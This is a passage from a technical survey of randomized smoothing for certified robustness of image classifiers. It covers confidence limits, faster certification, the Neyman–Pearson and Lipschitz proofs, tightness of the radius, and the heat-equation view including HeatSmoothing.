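1. Draw 100 samples. Put the most common class in one bucket, the second most common in another, and all the rest in a third.
2. If the third bucket has more votes than the second class, move its largest class into a bucket of its own. Repeat until it no longer does.
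3. Draw 10,000 new samples. Compute a lower limit for the top class and an upper limit for each other bucket, dividing α by the number of buckets.
4. Use the highest of these upper limits as the limit on p_B.

This is valid because a bucket's probability is at least as large as that of any class inside it. On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5, the method typically needed three to five buckets instead of 1,000 classes.

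To see the effect, suppose that 10,000 samples in the running example give A 9,000 votes and B 500, with the other 500 spread over minor classes:

| Method | Lower limit on p_A | Upper limit on p_B | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | 0.890 | not needed | 0.61 |
| Two-class, 1,000 limits | 0.885 | 0.061 | 0.69 |
| Two-class, three buckets | 0.889 | 0.058 | 0.70 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.73 |

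Most of the gain here comes from using p_B at all. But the one-class method does better when the votes are nearly unanimous: if all 10,000 samples agree, it gives 3.2σ, against 3.0σ for the two-class method with 1,000 limits. Delattre and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where the one-class method did better at low noise and the Bonferroni correction did better at high noise. The buckets came close to the better of the two and sometimes beat both. They show the gains in certified accuracy only as curves, and describe them as slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

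A simpler option uses only two limits, each with a failure probability of α/2: a lower limit for A, and an upper limit calculated from the largest rival vote count. If separate samples have already fixed A, the upper limit only has to cover the true runner-up. The largest rival count is at least as high as the true runner-up's count, and the upper limit rises with the count, so the limit is too low at most α/2 of the time. The total chance of error is therefore at most α. In the example, this option also gives a radius of 0.70. Delattre and colleagues call an α/2 split invalid, but their counterexample is about estimating several probabilities at once, and the certificate doesn't need a correct limit for every class.

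*Position* (2025), a paper on whether certificates make models secure, also uses limits on the top two classes. It cites Goodman's 1965 method for them.

### Reducing the cost

Certifying one image with 100,000 samples took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. If we only want to know whether the radius exceeds a chosen value, a few hundred samples are often enough.

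However, we can't recompute an ordinary confidence limit after each vote and stop once it is high enough, because each recomputation adds another chance of error. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at all sample sizes at once with total failure probability α. One construction updates the limit only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allows that update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α, however long sampling continues. Sampling can therefore stop as soon as the answer is clear, without weakening the guarantee. Other methods that *RRISE* lists allot fewer samples to easy inputs or reuse results from a closely related classifier.

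Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once on x instead of on noisy copies, and approximate its internal features near x by a linear function. Gaussian noise in the input then produces roughly Gaussian noise in the class scores. They convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes very little compute. The share of samples in which A has the highest probability replaces the share of votes. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary sampling and 1.2 for one of Voráček's confidence sequences. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

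These radii aren't certificates for the smoothed classifier. The confidence limit covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove an error bound only for the step from Gaussian class scores to the Dirichlet distribution, which is accurate when the scores vary little under the noise. They don't bound the error of the linear approximation, and they subtract neither error from the radius. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has length about 28, which is far too large to assume that a network behaves linearly.

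In the paper's own results for a network trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified a majority for the correct class on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the new method reported one on 85.4%. Since 100,000 real votes determine p_A to within about half a percentage point, the new method must be reporting majorities that don't exist for most of the images. The Lipschitz bound also doesn't apply to the approximation itself, because the linear function changes with x, so the result isn't a Gaussian average of one fixed function.

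*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also replaces sampling with a test that takes little compute, but states that its guarantee is weaker. The test can be as simple as checking whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, which the method sets using unlabelled images. The guarantee holds on average over future inputs, not for any particular one. For example, it might ensure that at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though a perturbation has changed their prediction. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. The test needed one run of the network, compared with 1,950 for ordinary smoothing, excluding the 50 runs that chose the label in both cases.

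The Lipschitz bound makes the threshold safe under attack. Whether the test makes an error on a noisy input is a yes-or-no function, so the probit score of its error rate changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With σ = 0.5, keeping the error rate below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%, on unperturbed images with the same noise is enough to keep it below 5% after any perturbation of length 0.14.

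## Is the radius the best possible, and does the proof avoid Neyman–Pearson?

Cohen and colleagues originally derived the certified radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about statistical tests. They compare x directly with x + δ and find the base classifier whose smoothed probability falls the most between the two points. This classifier also shows that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f.

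### The original proof

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule for deciding whether a single sample z came from a distribution X or a distribution Y. Among rules that wrongly answer "Y" for at most a fraction α of the samples from X, the best one correctly answers "Y" for the largest fraction of the samples from Y. This rule depends only on the likelihood ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z), the density of Y at z divided by the density of X there. It answers "Y" where the ratio is highest, then at progressively lower ratios until the fraction of wrong answers on samples from X reaches α.

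In certification, X is the distribution of noisy copies of x, and Y is the distribution of noisy copies of x + δ. Given that f returns class A with probability p under X, we want to know how low its probability of returning A under Y could be. That probability is lowest for a base classifier that returns A where the likelihood ratio of Y to X is lowest. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model as one that assigns the class to points that are likely under noise around the clean input and unlikely under noise around the perturbed one.

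The proof is short. Let S be the set where the ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that S holds a share p of the first cloud. Let h equal 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, and let f be any other function with values between 0 and 1 and the same average p over the first cloud. Then

∫ (f − h)(μ_Y − tμ_X) dz ≥ 0

because both factors are at most zero inside S and at least zero outside it. Since f and h have the same average under X, the term with t vanishes, and what remains is that f's average under Y is at least h's.

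It remains to find S for Gaussian noise. Writing z = x + ε, the likelihood ratio is

μ_Y/μ_X = exp(−‖ε − δ‖₂²/(2σ²)) / exp(−‖ε‖₂²/(2σ²)) = exp(δ·ε/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²))

The terms in ‖ε‖₂² cancel, so the ratio depends on the noise only through δ·ε and rises steadily in the direction of δ. The points with a low ratio therefore form a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. If u is the unit vector along δ, then S is the set where u·ε ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the centre of the noise by δ brings it closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖₂, which leaves the half-space with a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). For any base classifier, then,

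p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With σ = 0.5, p(x) = 0.9 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.25, the worst classifier returns A wherever the likelihood ratio is below about 1.67, or up to a distance of 0.64 from x in the direction of δ. Its smoothed probability at x + δ is Φ(1.28 − 0.5) ≈ 0.78, which equals the Lipschitz lower bound.

For several classes, Cohen and colleagues repeat the argument for a rival class B, whose share at x + δ is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Class A has a larger share than B as long as its lower bound exceeds this upper bound, which gives the two-class radius again.

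### The same inequality from the gradient bound

The Lipschitz proof starts from the gradient bound ‖∇p‖₂ ≤ I(p)/σ, which means that the slope of the probit score is at most 1/σ everywhere. Integrating along the line from x to x + δ and applying Φ gives the same inequality that Cohen and colleagues proved, so the two proofs certify the same radius for every input.

Conversely, if the inequality holds for every δ, we can subtract p(x) from both sides, divide by the length of δ and let that length go to zero. This gives the gradient bound.

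Bobkov (1999), in *The Size of Singular Component and Shift Inequalities*, proved this equivalence twenty years before the machine learning papers, for a general family of such bounds. Let R_t(p) be the largest probability that a bound allows after a shift of length t. Bobkov requires that a shift of t followed by a shift of s give the same limit as a single shift of t + s:

R_{t+s}(p) = R_t(R_s(p))

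The bound for finite shifts is then equivalent to bounding the gradient by the rate at which R_t(p) grows at t = 0. For standard Gaussian noise, R_t(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t), so this rate is the Gaussian profile I(p). Bobkov derives the shift inequality from the gradient bound, which is essentially the Lipschitz proof. He was working in pure probability theory, studying how much a distribution can differ from a shifted copy of itself.

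Adding up the worst cases for many small steps gives a tight bound here because the same classifier is the worst at every step. A half-space perpendicular to u is the worst classifier for the first small step, and after that step it is still a half-space perpendicular to u, with its boundary a little closer. In other problems, such a sum is often too pessimistic because the worst case for one step may be incompatible with the worst case for the next.

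### Does the Lipschitz proof do without Neyman–Pearson?

In their proof, Salman and colleagues cite no result about hypothesis tests and form no likelihood ratio. Brau and colleagues also derive the radius directly from the Lipschitz property. The Lipschitz view therefore seems to make the Neyman–Pearson lemma unnecessary.

Differentiating the likelihood ratio shows otherwise. For a move of length s in the direction u, the ratio is

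Λ_s(ε) = exp(s(u·ε)/σ² − s²/(2σ²))

We can use it to write the smoothed probability at the new point as an average over noise around the old one, p(x + su) = E[f(x + ε) Λ_s(ε)]. At s = 0 the ratio equals 1 everywhere, and its derivative with respect to s is (u·ε)/σ². Differentiating the average at s = 0 therefore gives

u·∇p(x) = E[(u·ε) f(x + ε)]/σ²

This is Stein's formula, the starting point of the Lipschitz proof. Its factor (u·ε)/σ² is the derivative of the likelihood ratio at zero shift.

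The next step of the Lipschitz proof finds the f, among those with average p, that makes this expression largest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the f that makes E[f(x + ε) Λ_s(ε)] largest under the same condition. In both cases, the best f gives its "yes" votes to the top-ranked noise vectors. The ranking is by Λ_s in the Neyman–Pearson proof and by the derivative of Λ_s in the Lipschitz proof, but the two rankings are identical because Λ_s increases with u·ε for every s > 0. (Cohen and colleagues' half-space faces the other way because they want the largest fall in p, while Salman and colleagues look for the largest rise.) The infinitesimal version is also known in statistics, where the derivative of the log-likelihood is called the score, and a test that compares the score with a threshold is the most powerful one for detecting very small shifts.

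Both proofs also show that the ranking is optimal in the same way, by integrating a product of two factors that have the same sign everywhere. The Lipschitz proof uses E[(u·ε − c)(h − f)] ≥ 0, and the original uses ∫(f − h)(μ_Y − tμ_X) dz ≥ 0. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses a product of the same kind to prove Chernoff and Scheffé's generalization of the lemma, which fixes the averages of f under several distributions instead of one.

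The one technical difference is that the lemma compares two probability densities, and the derivative of a Gaussian density isn't a density, since it is negative on half the space. Salman and colleagues therefore couldn't have cited the lemma in its usual form. But the lemma's proof never uses the fact that μ_Y is positive, so it works unchanged with the derivative in place of μ_Y.

The Lipschitz proof does not cite Neyman–Pearson, but it proves the lemma again for an infinitesimal shift. The Lipschitz property can be proved with or without the lemma. The other 2019 proof, by Levine, Singla and Feizi, explicitly uses Cohen and colleagues' version of it, while a proof based on heat flow uses no exchange argument.

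The Lipschitz proof is simpler and more general. Ranking by u·ε needs no exponentials, and the result holds for any smoothed function with values between 0 and 1, so the margin rule can use it. The original proof has the advantage of directly producing the worst classifier for a given δ, which we need to show that the radius is the best possible.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight. Suppose we know only that the base classifier gives class A a smoothed probability of p_A at x, and no other class more than p_B. A certificate has to hold for every classifier that fits this description. Each of them has its own true radius, the largest distance within which its smoothed prediction stays the same. The certified radius R is tight because it equals the smallest of these true radii, so any larger value would be false for at least one of these classifiers.

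With two classes, the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is the best possible because a half-space classifier whose boundary is at distance R from x attains it. Smoothing doesn't move this boundary, so a perturbation straight towards it changes the prediction if it is longer than R.

With more classes, the worst case consists of two parallel half-spaces. Choose any direction u and let the base classifier return

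- A where u·ε ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A),
- B where u·ε ≥ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B),
- other classes in the gap between them.

Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. Class A then ends at a distance of 0.64 from x and B begins at 0.82, with the remaining 5% of the noise falling between them. As the input moves along u, A loses probability and B gains it, each as fast as possible. They tie at 0.73, which is the two-class radius, and beyond that B is more probable than A.

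The construction needs p_A + p_B ≤ 1, since otherwise the two half-spaces would overlap and f would have to assign two labels to the same point. The true probabilities always satisfy this condition, but confidence limits on them may not. For example, if sampling gives a lower limit of 0.9 on p_A and an upper limit of 0.15 on p_B, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.58 for σ = 0.5. But if p_A is at least 0.9, p_B can be at most 0.10, and using 0.10 instead of 0.15 raises the radius to 0.64.

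If the gap holds more than p_B, it has to be split among several classes. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the gap holds half of the noise, so filling it takes at least five other classes with no more than 10% each. If p_A and p_B are the true values for a real classifier, there are always enough classes.

Because u can be any direction, for every perturbation longer than R there is some classifier with the same p_A and p_B that does not return A at the perturbed input. The region that Gaussian noise certifies is therefore exactly an L2 ball of radius R. Two earlier certificates for the same noise, one based on differential privacy and the other on information theory, were not tight. Cohen and colleagues note that the smoothed classifier is always more robust than either certificate indicates.

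Whether a radius is tight depends on what is known about the classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls σΦ⁻¹(p_A) the tightest radius given only the top class's probability, then gives the larger two-class radius for when the runner-up's probability, p_B, is also known. The radius can grow because knowing p_B rules out some of the classifiers that were possible before. Any further fact about f either raises the smallest true radius among the classifiers that remain possible or leaves it unchanged, as Delattre and colleagues observe for a known Lipschitz constant.

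### How far the true radius can exceed the certified one

A tight radius needn't be the true radius of a particular classifier. For a two-class base classifier, the two are equal only if it is a half-space classifier. This follows from a theorem in *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (Liehr, 2026), which Liehr credits to work by Li and Kuelbs from 1998. The theorem states the shift inequality and its cases of equality. A set loses as much probability as the bound allows only if it is a half-space perpendicular to the shift, apart from differences of zero volume. If A's region has any other shape, p is still above ½ at every point at distance R from x. Since p is continuous, it stays above ½ for some distance beyond R in every direction.

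To see how large the difference can be, suppose that class A fills a slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries, each at a distance of 1.645σ from x. Everything outside the slab belongs to class B. The noise crosses each boundary 5% of the time, so p_A = 0.9 and the certified radius is 1.28σ. After a move of length tσ straight towards one boundary, the smoothed probability of A is

Φ(t + 1.645) − Φ(t − 1.645)

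an expression that Pinelis (2022), in *Exact lower and upper bounds for shifts of Gaussian measures*, uses to study shifts of symmetric convex sets. The table compares it with the half-space that has the same p_A.

| Distance moved | Half-space | Slab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5σ | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 1.0σ | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 1.28σ | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1.64σ | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The slab's prediction first changes at 1.64σ, so the certificate covers only 78% of the true radius. Moving parallel to the boundaries never changes the prediction. The half-space's "no" votes are all on one side of x, so moving in that direction brings the input closer to all of them. In the slab, the "no" votes are split evenly between two sides, so moving toward one half takes the input away from the other.

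Sampling p_A at x can't distinguish the slab from the half-space, since both give 90%. Measuring the gradient could distinguish them, because it is zero at the centre of the slab and as large as possible for the half-space. Levine and colleagues show that the slab is the worst case among classifiers with p_A = 0.9 and zero gradient.

Cohen and colleagues construct a more extreme example in which the certified radius is arbitrarily small while the true radius is infinite. Suppose the base classifier returns B within 0.613σ of x along a one-dimensional input, and A everywhere else. At x, class A has a probability of 0.54, which certifies a radius of only 0.1σ. But B's probability is highest at x, because a Gaussian puts more probability on an interval centred at its mean than on any other interval of the same width. B's probability therefore never exceeds 0.46, and the smoothed classifier returns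 A for every input.

In high dimensions, the true radius can be much larger than the certified one even when A has a simple shape. Suppose A is a ball centred on x that holds 90% of the noise, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The certified radius is again 1.28σ. The squared length of the noise is nearly constant, at about 3,072σ², and the ball's squared radius is about 3,173σ². Moving the input by r adds r² to the typical squared distance from the centre, so half of the noisy copies leave the ball once r² reaches about 101σ². The true radius is therefore about 10σ, nearly eight times the certified one.

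The gap can also be small. Levine and colleagues certified points from the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which two classes spiral around each other. In many places the certified discs of the two classes nearly touched along the decision boundary, so no certificate could do much better there.

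## What does the heat equation say about smoothing?

Raising σ changes the smoothed probability at every input. The heat equation, which physicists use to calculate how heat spreads through a material, describes this change exactly. It shows which features of a base classifier remain after smoothing. Some researchers have also tried to use it to avoid sampling.

### From a Gaussian average to the heat equation

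Mathematicians call the Gaussian average of a function its Weierstrass transform, after Karl Weierstrass, who used it to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Salman and colleagues use this name for the smoothed probability p. The "Gaussian blur" in photo editors is the same operation in two dimensions, applied to a picture. Randomized smoothing instead blurs a classifier, whose input is a whole picture, so for CIFAR-10 the blur takes place in 3,072 dimensions.

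Let s = σ² be the variance of the noise, and treat it as time. At s = 0 there is no noise and p equals the base classifier f. From then on,

∂p/∂s = ½Δp

where the Laplacian Δp is the sum of the second derivatives of p over all d coordinates. To check this, recall that p is an integral of f weighted by the Gaussian density g(z) = (2πs)^(−d/2) · e^(−‖z‖₂²/(2s)), and that x and s appear only in g. Differentiating g gives

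∂g/∂s = ½(‖z‖₂²/s² − d/s) g and Δg = (‖z‖₂²/s² − d/s) g

The first is half the second, so g satisfies the heat equation, and so does any average weighted by g.

In physical terms, f is a starting temperature, 1 degree where the base classifier outputs yes and 0 degrees where it outputs no. If the points around x are on average warmer than x, the Laplacian at x is positive and x warms up. For the one-dimensional step, the point x = 0.5 is on the warm side. It starts at 1 degree and cools as heat flows across the boundary, so p falls to 0.98 at σ = 0.25, 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.69 at σ = 1.

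### Three conventions for time

Other texts measure time differently. Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, note that the literature often sets σ² = 2t, which removes the ½ from the equation. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, put σ² into the equation and always solve it up to time 1.

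| Equation | Time at which the noise level is σ |
|---|---|
| ∂p/∂s = ½Δp | s = σ² |
| ∂p/∂t = Δp | t = σ²/2 |
| ∂p/∂t = (σ²/2)Δp | t = 1 |

All three give the same p. Mistakes come from combining the equation in one row with the time in another. Running ∂p/∂t = Δp until t = σ² gives noise of variance 2σ², so someone who wanted σ = 0.5 would get 0.71. The name "Weierstrass transform" is also ambiguous about variance. The usual textbook version has variance 2, while Salman and colleagues use variance 1.

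### Smoothness, range and repeated smoothing

For any σ above 0, p is infinitely differentiable and even analytic, so its values in one small region determine it everywhere. A smoothed probability therefore can't be constant in one region and vary in another, the way a hard classifier's output does.

Because p is an average of f, its values also stay between the minimum and maximum of f. At a local peak of p, the Laplacian is zero or negative, so the peak can't grow.

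Running the equation for time s₁ and then for time s₂ is the same as running it once for s₁ + s₂. Variances add, so smoothing with σ₁ and then with σ₂ equals smoothing once with

√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The squares of the noise levels add, so smoothing with 0.3 and then 0.4 is equivalent to smoothing once with 0.5, and smoothing twice with 0.25 is equivalent to smoothing once with about 0.35. This rule applies to the probabilities. If we convert them to labels after the first round and then smooth the labels, the result is generally different, because picking the largest probability isn't an averaging operation.

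### Why fine detail disappears

Suppose f varies as a wave in some direction, f(x) = ½ + a·cos(k u·x), where u is a unit vector and k is the frequency. The period, or distance from one crest to the next, is 2π/k. Taking the Laplacian of the wave multiplies it by −k², so the heat equation leaves its shape alone and shrinks its amplitude at the rate da/ds = −½k²a. After smoothing with noise level σ, the amplitude is

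a · exp(−σ²k²/2)

Because k is squared in the exponent, short waves fade much faster than long ones. At σ = 0.25, a wave of period 1 has k = 2π and keeps exp(−1.23) = 29% of its amplitude. Halving the period to 0.5 multiplies the exponent by four, which leaves exp(−4.93) = 0.7% of the amplitude.

| Period | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
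| 1 | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Only the ratio of period to noise level matters, so each doubling of σ moves every value up one row.

These waves are patterns in the space of all images, not stripes in a picture. A hard classifier has stripes of period 1 if its answer switches between yes and no every 0.5 units as we change an image in one direction. Smoothing this classifier with σ = 0.25 gives probabilities between 0.31 and 0.69. In the middle of a "yes" stripe, the certified radius is 0.12, about half the true distance of 0.25 to the edge. With stripes of period 0.5, the probabilities lie between 0.495 and 0.505, and the radius is at most 0.003. Even with 100,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues' procedure would abstain more often than not, because that is too few to show a majority.

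Equal stripes keep their labels because "yes" and "no" are in balance, but an isolated band of "yes" surrounded by "no" can lose its label altogether. If the band has width w, the highest value of p is 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1, which is below ½ when w is less than 1.35σ. Smoothing therefore erases bands narrower than 0.34 at σ = 0.25 and narrower than 1.35 at σ = 1. It also erases any "yes" region that fits inside such a band. The smoothed classifier gets wrong any images whose correct classification depends on regions this thin.

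This is one reason accuracy falls as σ grows. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) applied Cohen and colleagues' method to CIFAR-10 and found that the share of images it both classified correctly and certified at radius 0.25 was 63% with σ = 0.25, 55% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. Each noise level had its own base classifier, trained on images with that amount of noise, so the figures don't show the effect of blurring one fixed classifier. But training can't avoid the loss of detail, because equal hard stripes already have the largest wave at their period that a repeating pattern with values between 0 and 1 can have, and smoothing reduces that wave by the factor in the table.

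### Why undoing the transform is unstable

Recovering f from p would require running the heat equation backwards, which multiplies each wave by exp(+σ²k²/2). At σ = 0.25 this factor is 3.4 for period 1, 139 for period 0.5 and about 370 million for period 0.25. Any estimate of p contains some sampling error. An error of 0.001 in the wave of period 0.5 would grow to 0.14, and the same error at period 0.25 would grow to about 370,000. Very different base classifiers can therefore have smoothed probabilities that are too similar to distinguish with any realistic number of samples.

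The inverse is still useful for functions that have a known formula and little fine detail. Dufraiche and colleagues study training on data to which people have added Gaussian noise to protect their privacy. Noise in the data turns the average training loss into its Weierstrass transform, which can have its minimum in a different place. For a smooth enough function f, they write the transform and its inverse as series of repeated Laplacians:

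- transform: f + (σ²/2)Δf + (σ²/2)²Δ²f/2! + …
- inverse: f − (σ²/2)Δf + (σ²/2)²Δ²f/2! − …

Each Laplacian multiplies a wave by −k², so the first series adds up to exp(−σ²k²/2), as above. The series are valid if f is infinitely differentiable, its repeated Laplacians don't grow too fast, and σ is below a limit that depends on that growth. The limit on σ² is half as large for the inverse as for the transform. A hard classifier doesn't meet these conditions because it has jumps.

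An exponential loss e^(−θ·x) qualifies. Its Laplacian is ‖θ‖₂² times the loss, so smoothing multiplies the loss by exp(σ²‖θ‖₂²/2), and dividing by the same factor undoes this. In experiments with a million synthetic examples, ordinary training on noisy data converged to a different model from training on the original data, while training with the corrected loss approached the right one. The correction makes individual gradient estimates more variable. It works because it inverts a loss whose formula is known exactly, rather than a function estimated from samples.

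### HeatSmoothing

Campbell and colleagues proposed HeatSmoothing, which avoids sampling by training a second network to output, in a single run, the Gaussian average of the first network's outputs around x.

They start from a trained network f⁰ = f, discard the training labels, and retrain in n rounds. Each round looks for a network v that minimises

E[ ½‖v(x) − fᵏ(x)‖₂² + λ(hσ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖₂² ], with h = 1/n

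where the average is over training images x and fᵏ is the network from the previous round. The first term keeps v close to fᵏ. The second is a gradient penalty, which makes v flatter. The constant λ gives the penalty extra weight, because the first term was otherwise far larger early in training.

The link with the heat equation has three steps:

1. Divide the time from 0 to 1 into n steps of length h, and replace the time derivative by a difference. The heat equation becomes (fᵏ⁺¹ − fᵏ)/h = (σ²/2)Δfᵏ⁺¹.
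2. By a standard result in the calculus of variations, the function v that minimises the integral of ½(v − fᵏ)² + (c/2)‖∇v‖₂² satisfies v − fᵏ = cΔv.
3. With c = hσ²/2 the two equations are the same, so minimising the loss advances the heat equation by one step.

After n rounds, the last network should be close to the Gaussian average of f.

One of several approximations in this argument is the finite time step, which leaves too much fine detail. Each step of size h multiplies a wave of wavenumber k by 1/(1 + hσ²k²/2) instead of exp(−hσ²k²/2). With five steps and σ = 0.25, a wave of period 1 keeps 33% of its amplitude instead of 29%, and one of period 0.5 keeps 3.2% instead of 0.7%.

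The penalty weight is also wrong. The published loss has c = λhσ², which is 2λ times the value in step 3. With λ = 5, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, exact minimisation would give ten times the intended variance, which means a noise level of about 0.32 instead of 0.1.

The most serious problem is that the loss evaluates the network f only at the clean training images. Step 2 integrates over all inputs equally, and Campbell and colleagues assume that the data are spread almost uniformly, but real images occupy a tiny part of the input space. At σ = 0.1 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has length 5.5, so the Gaussian average at x depends on the values of f about that far from x. Two networks that agree on the clean training images but disagree on noisy copies have different Gaussian averages, yet they give the same loss in the first round.

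### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments compare HeatSmoothing with an undefended network, Cohen and colleagues' training on noisy images, and Salman and colleagues' adversarial training. One measure is the median distance at which projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient in small steps, changed the prediction. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded only if it pushed the right class out of the top five.

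| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
| σ and λ | 0.1 and 5 | 0.25 and 100 |
| Retraining | 5 rounds of 200 passes through the data | 5 rounds of 15 passes |
| Attack distance, HeatSmoothing | 0.77 | 2.29 |
| Attack distance, training on noise | 0.74 | 2.68 |
| Attack distance, adversarial training | 0.77 | 3.56 |
| Attack distance, undefended | 0.71 | 1.03 |

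On CIFAR-10, HeatSmoothing had higher certified accuracy than both rivals, but the attack distances were nearly the same for all three methods and the undefended network. On ImageNet, it did worse than both rivals. Each round took about two days, and Campbell and colleagues ran out of time and stopped early. Because the network's outputs were too large, they also had to replace the squared distance in the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a change the derivation above doesn't cover.

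Classifying a CIFAR-10 image on a graphics processor took 8 milliseconds, compared with 40 for ordinary smoothing. Certifying one took 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.41.

### What the certificate covers

Certification is hardly any faster because it still uses sampling. Campbell and colleagues run Cohen and colleagues' procedure on the retrained network v, with 10,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. They skip only the small first batch, which is normally used to choose the class to test.

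The resulting radius is valid for v smoothed again with fresh noise, but not for v used on its own, which is the fast classifier that the method offers. At a perturbed input inside the radius, the majority vote over noisy copies can't change, but a single run of v might return another class. Even if v were the exact Gaussian average of f at noise level σ, smoothing its probabilities again at that level would give the average at √2·σ, which differs from both f and v.

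They also apply the linear Lipschitz bound directly to v's output, which needs only one run of v. The bound is proved for exact Gaussian averages, but v is only trained to approximate one, so the proof does not guarantee the bound for v.

They judge the resemblance by the certified radius, on the grounds that a larger radius implies a better approximation. This doesn't follow, because a network that returns the same class for every input gets the largest radius the samples allow and may be nothing like the Gaussian average of f. A direct test would compare v(x) with the average of f over many noisy copies of x.

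A certificate for v alone is possible if we can bound its error. Suppose that v's probability for class A is within e of the exact average p at every input. Then p(x) is at least v(x) − e, and v still gives A a majority wherever p is above ½ + e. The Lipschitz bound gives the radius

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(v(x) − e) − Φ⁻¹(½ + e))

With σ = 0.5, v(x) = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the radius is 0.46 instead of 0.64. Proving that the error is at most e is difficult because the bound has to hold at every point the adversary could reach, and measuring the error on test images can't establish that.

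### Later attempts to replace sampling

A follow-up, *Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020), shortens the ImageNet retraining to a single pass through the data. The right class was among the retrained network's top five for 86.1% of images, compared with 85.3% for Cohen and colleagues' network and 78.8% for Salman and colleagues'. The method also raised the median certified radius of an adversarially trained network from 0.08 to 0.42.

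The new loss is further from the heat equation. For half of the training images, it adds noise to the input of v but not to the input of f, so it trains v to match f's output on the clean image when given the noisy one. This is a good way to make a network's votes consistent under noise, which would by itself raise the certified radius, but it doesn't compute the average of f. The paper lists the method as certified with evaluation in one run, although its radii again come from sampling around the retrained network.

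Bhardwaj and colleagues dropped the heat equation and trained a second network to predict each class's share of the votes from the clean image. To get the training targets, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, which took 180 to 190 hours. Unlike HeatSmoothing, this method learns from what the base classifier does on noisy inputs. Computing a radius took about 20 milliseconds instead of 11.5 seconds.

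The method then calculates a confidence limit as if the predicted votes were real, so the limit allows for sampling error but not for errors in the prediction. At σ = 0.25 the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for about a fifth of the test images, by 27% to 33% on average, counting only cases where both exceeded 0.25. A sampled radius is slightly below the true one, but with 100,000 samples the difference is usually far too small to explain errors of that size. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates need stronger mathematical support.

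Lin and colleagues raise the same objection to this method, but the Dirichlet approximation they use in place of sampling also leaves part of its error without a bound. Voráček's confidence sequences keep the guarantee because they are still computed from counts of real votes.

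## Can the Lipschitz bound be proved from the heat equation?

Mathematicians who study heat flow proved the Lipschitz bound more than twenty years before machine learning researchers did. They started from the heat equation and tracked how steep the smoothed probability p can be as the noise level grows. This proof doesn't require finding a worst-case classifier, and it gives a stronger bound for soft base classifiers.

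### The inequality of Bakry and Ledoux

In 1996 the mathematicians Dominique Bakry and Michel Ledoux proved an inequality that, in the notation used here, reads

σ²‖∇p(x)‖₂² ≤ I(p(x))² − (E[I(f(x + ε))])²

Here I is the Gaussian profile and f is any measurable function with values between 0 and 1. The last term is a square, so dropping it can only weaken the inequality. This leaves the gradient bound ‖∇p‖₂ ≤ I(p)/σ, and the chain rule then gives the Lipschitz bound for the probit score.

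Bakry, Gentil and Ledoux (2012) write out this last step in *On Harnack Inequalities and Optimal Transportation*. Their Corollary 2.2 states that Φ⁻¹ of a heat-averaged function is Lipschitz, and they derive most of the paper's other inequalities from it.

The paper's notation makes the result hard to recognise. The paper uses the equation ∂p/∂t = Δp, so the noise has variance 2t at time t, and writes σ(t) for a quantity that equals 2t on flat space. There, σ(t) is the variance σ², and the Lipschitz constant 1/√σ(t) is the familiar 1/σ. For example, a noise level of σ = 0.5 corresponds to t = 0.125, which gives σ(t) = 0.25 and a Lipschitz constant of 2.

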